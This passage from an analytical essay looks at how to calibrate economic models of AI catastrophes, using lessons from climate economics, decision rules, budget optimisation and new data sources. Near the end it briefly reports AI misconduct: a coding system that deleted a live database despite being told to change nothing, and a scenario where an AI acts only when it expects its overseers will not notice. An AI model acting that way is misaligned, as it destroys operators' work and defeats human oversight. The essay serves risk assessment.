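Climate modellers can at least measure the cause of the damage with a thermometer. AI capability has no equivalent measure, because a system may beat experts at one task and fail at an easier one. Tests also become less useful as models approach the maximum score. Sarma and colleagues give the example of MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, on which the best models rose from about 43 per cent in 2020 to 86 per cent in 2023. Many leading models then scored in the high 80s, so the exam was of little use for comparing them. A modeller who used it to measure capability would have seen almost no change while AI continued to improve.

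A recent mistake in climate economics shows the value of outside checks. In April 2024 *Nature* published a study of how warming affects economic growth, which central banks later used widely, according to Bloomberg's *Climate Study Widely Used by Central Banks Retracted Over Errors* (2025). The study projected that world output would be 62 per cent lower by 2100, about three times the loss in similar earlier work. Critics traced the difference to anomalies in the data for one country, Uzbekistan (Retraction Watch, 2025). The researchers retracted the paper in December 2025.

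The revised version of a retracted *Nature* study on climate damage reduced the expected loss of income after 26 years from 19 to 17 per cent and widened the range of uncertainty, although one critic said it still ignored important correlations between regions. It still found that damage by mid-century would exceed the cost of cutting emissions, according to *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025), a statement from PIK, the researchers' institute. Critics could find the error in the original study because they had the data and earlier estimates to compare it with. Anyone who suspected a similar error in a model of an AI take-off would have no such data or estimates.

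Robust decision rules do not remove the dispute over which impact models are plausible. When Rennels and colleagues compared climate policies by regret, the largest regrets came mostly from models in which warming permanently slows economic growth, rather than reducing output year by year. Anyone who considers those models implausible has a reason to reject the recommendation for rapid emissions cuts.

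Adding AI to a climate model widens the range further. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* uses DICE to estimate the social cost of carbon, the harm from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. With weak climate policy and the same climate equations, the cost in 2100 is $376 if AI affects growth much as earlier information technology did, and $4,107 if AI brings a new industrial revolution.

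### Conclusions that survive, and some that don't

Some findings don't depend on an impact model. For example, RAND's games can reveal that a legal power is missing, and that finding holds whether a rogue AI would cause $1 billion or $10 trillion in harm.

Other conclusions can be drawn without calibrated models because they hold over a wide range of numbers. Suppose officials can agree only that the loss from waiting in a take-off would be between 70 and 150. If the other losses in the invented table are right and the chance of a take-off is 5 per cent, waiting has a lower expected loss than preparing over that whole range, but preparing is better under minimax regret. The officials still have to choose a rule, and a better estimate of that loss would not help them choose.

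A break-even point can also be useful without calibration. An adviser who cannot estimate the loss from a take-off can still tell a minister that anyone who recommends waiting must believe the loss is below 160.

Cost-benefit ratios are much more fragile, because the hurricane used to price the damage can decide whether a programme is worth funding. Suppose a programme costs $5 billion a year and reduces the damage from a national computer lockout by a tenth, and a lockout has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year. The programme prevents an average of $1.28 billion of damage a year, or 26 cents for each dollar spent, using the price based on Hurricane Sandy, and $25.4 billion, or about $5 for each dollar, using the price based on Hurricane Maria.

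Working out the best amount to spend is harder, because the government also has to know how much each extra dollar achieves. Take a disaster with an expected cost of $500 billion, and suppose that spending x billion dollars on preparations reduces that cost to:

500 × k ÷ (x + k)

Here k is the spending, in billions of dollars, that would halve the damage. Adding x to the remaining damage and minimising the total gives the best budget:

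x = √(500 × k) − k, or zero if that is negative

If $10 billion would halve the damage, the government should spend about $61 billion. If halving it takes $100 billion, the best budget rises to $124 billion. If it takes $500 billion, the government should spend nothing. Finding out that preparations work less well than expected could therefore be a reason to spend more or to stop altogether. No one has measured how much spending it would take to halve the damage from any AI catastrophe.

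Trade-offs between threats are also difficult because the harms differ in kind. With a life valued at $50,000, Stix and colleagues' lethal virus costs 53 times as much as their blackouts. At $5 million, which is nearer to the values American regulators use, it would cost over 5,000 times as much. The virus is worse either way, but a government that divided its budget in proportion to the harm would divide it very differently depending on which value it used. The severity scores of 1 to 3 in Mengesha and colleagues' capability matrix avoid this false precision, but a government couldn't use them to decide how much protection against cyberattacks to give up to reduce the risk of a pandemic.

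### What new data could calibrate

Researchers and governments are already collecting data that could improve parts of an impact model.

| Data | What they could help calibrate | What they would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Trials of AI tools at work | The effect of a particular tool on a particular task | The effect on the whole economy |
| Surveys of firms' use of AI | The delay between what AI can do and what firms use it for | Whether far more capable AI would spread faster |
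| Employment and wage records | How many displaced people find work, how soon and at what pay | Job losses much faster than any so far |
| Incident reports | How often AI systems ignore instructions, and the cost of stopping them | Rare catastrophes |
| AI companies' internal records | How much AI speeds up AI research | How quickly the results affect everyone else |

Data on adoption and employment may be the most valuable for economic policy, as the survey by Karger and colleagues suggested. Such data could also narrow the range for GATE's elasticity of substitution between tasks.

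The early evidence is difficult to interpret because it fits two explanations that imply very different futures. Sarma and colleagues cite research on Danish workers that found hardly any effect on the labour market up to early 2024. This might mean that AI spreads slowly, or it might reflect what economists call a productivity J-curve, in which companies spend years reorganising around a new technology before output rises.

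Researchers also need to repeat measurements often. In a randomised trial by METR, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer when they used AI, though they believed it had made them 20 per cent faster. The trial is a good reason to measure productivity instead of asking people about it. But it tested tools from early 2025, so a modeller who used the 19 per cent figure in late 2026 would be describing software that much more capable agents have replaced.

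Employment records might not show a take-off at all if progress sped up inside AI companies before their products reached other firms. The best evidence would be the companies' own records of, for example, how much of their research code AI writes and whether experiments finish sooner. Most of these records are secret. Sarma and colleagues suggest that companies could share them with regulators or independent evaluators through a trusted group.

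New laws are likely to improve incident data. A Californian law requires developers of the most advanced AI to report critical safety incidents, including loss of control, according to Stix and colleagues. They mention a coding system that deleted a company's live database after being explicitly told to change nothing. Reports of many such cases would help modellers estimate how often these failures happen, how long people take to notice them and how much the repairs cost.

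Extending the pattern to larger disasters assumes that catastrophes have the same causes as small accidents. Suppose the reports showed 100 incidents a year costing more than $1 million and ten costing more than $10 million. If the number continued to fall tenfold with each tenfold rise in cost, a disaster costing more than $1 trillion would happen about once in 10,000 years. But the causes may differ. In one scenario whose cost Stix and colleagues estimated, the AI system acts only when it is confident that its overseers will not notice. Such a system might cause no medium-sized incidents before a catastrophe.

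These records would show how well a response works only if somebody tries it. Governments can test economic policies by comparing regions, for example by starting a retraining scheme in some a year before others. They cannot do this for containing a rogue AI that has spread around the world, so estimates of how well containment would work will have to come from exercises, technical trials and smaller incidents.
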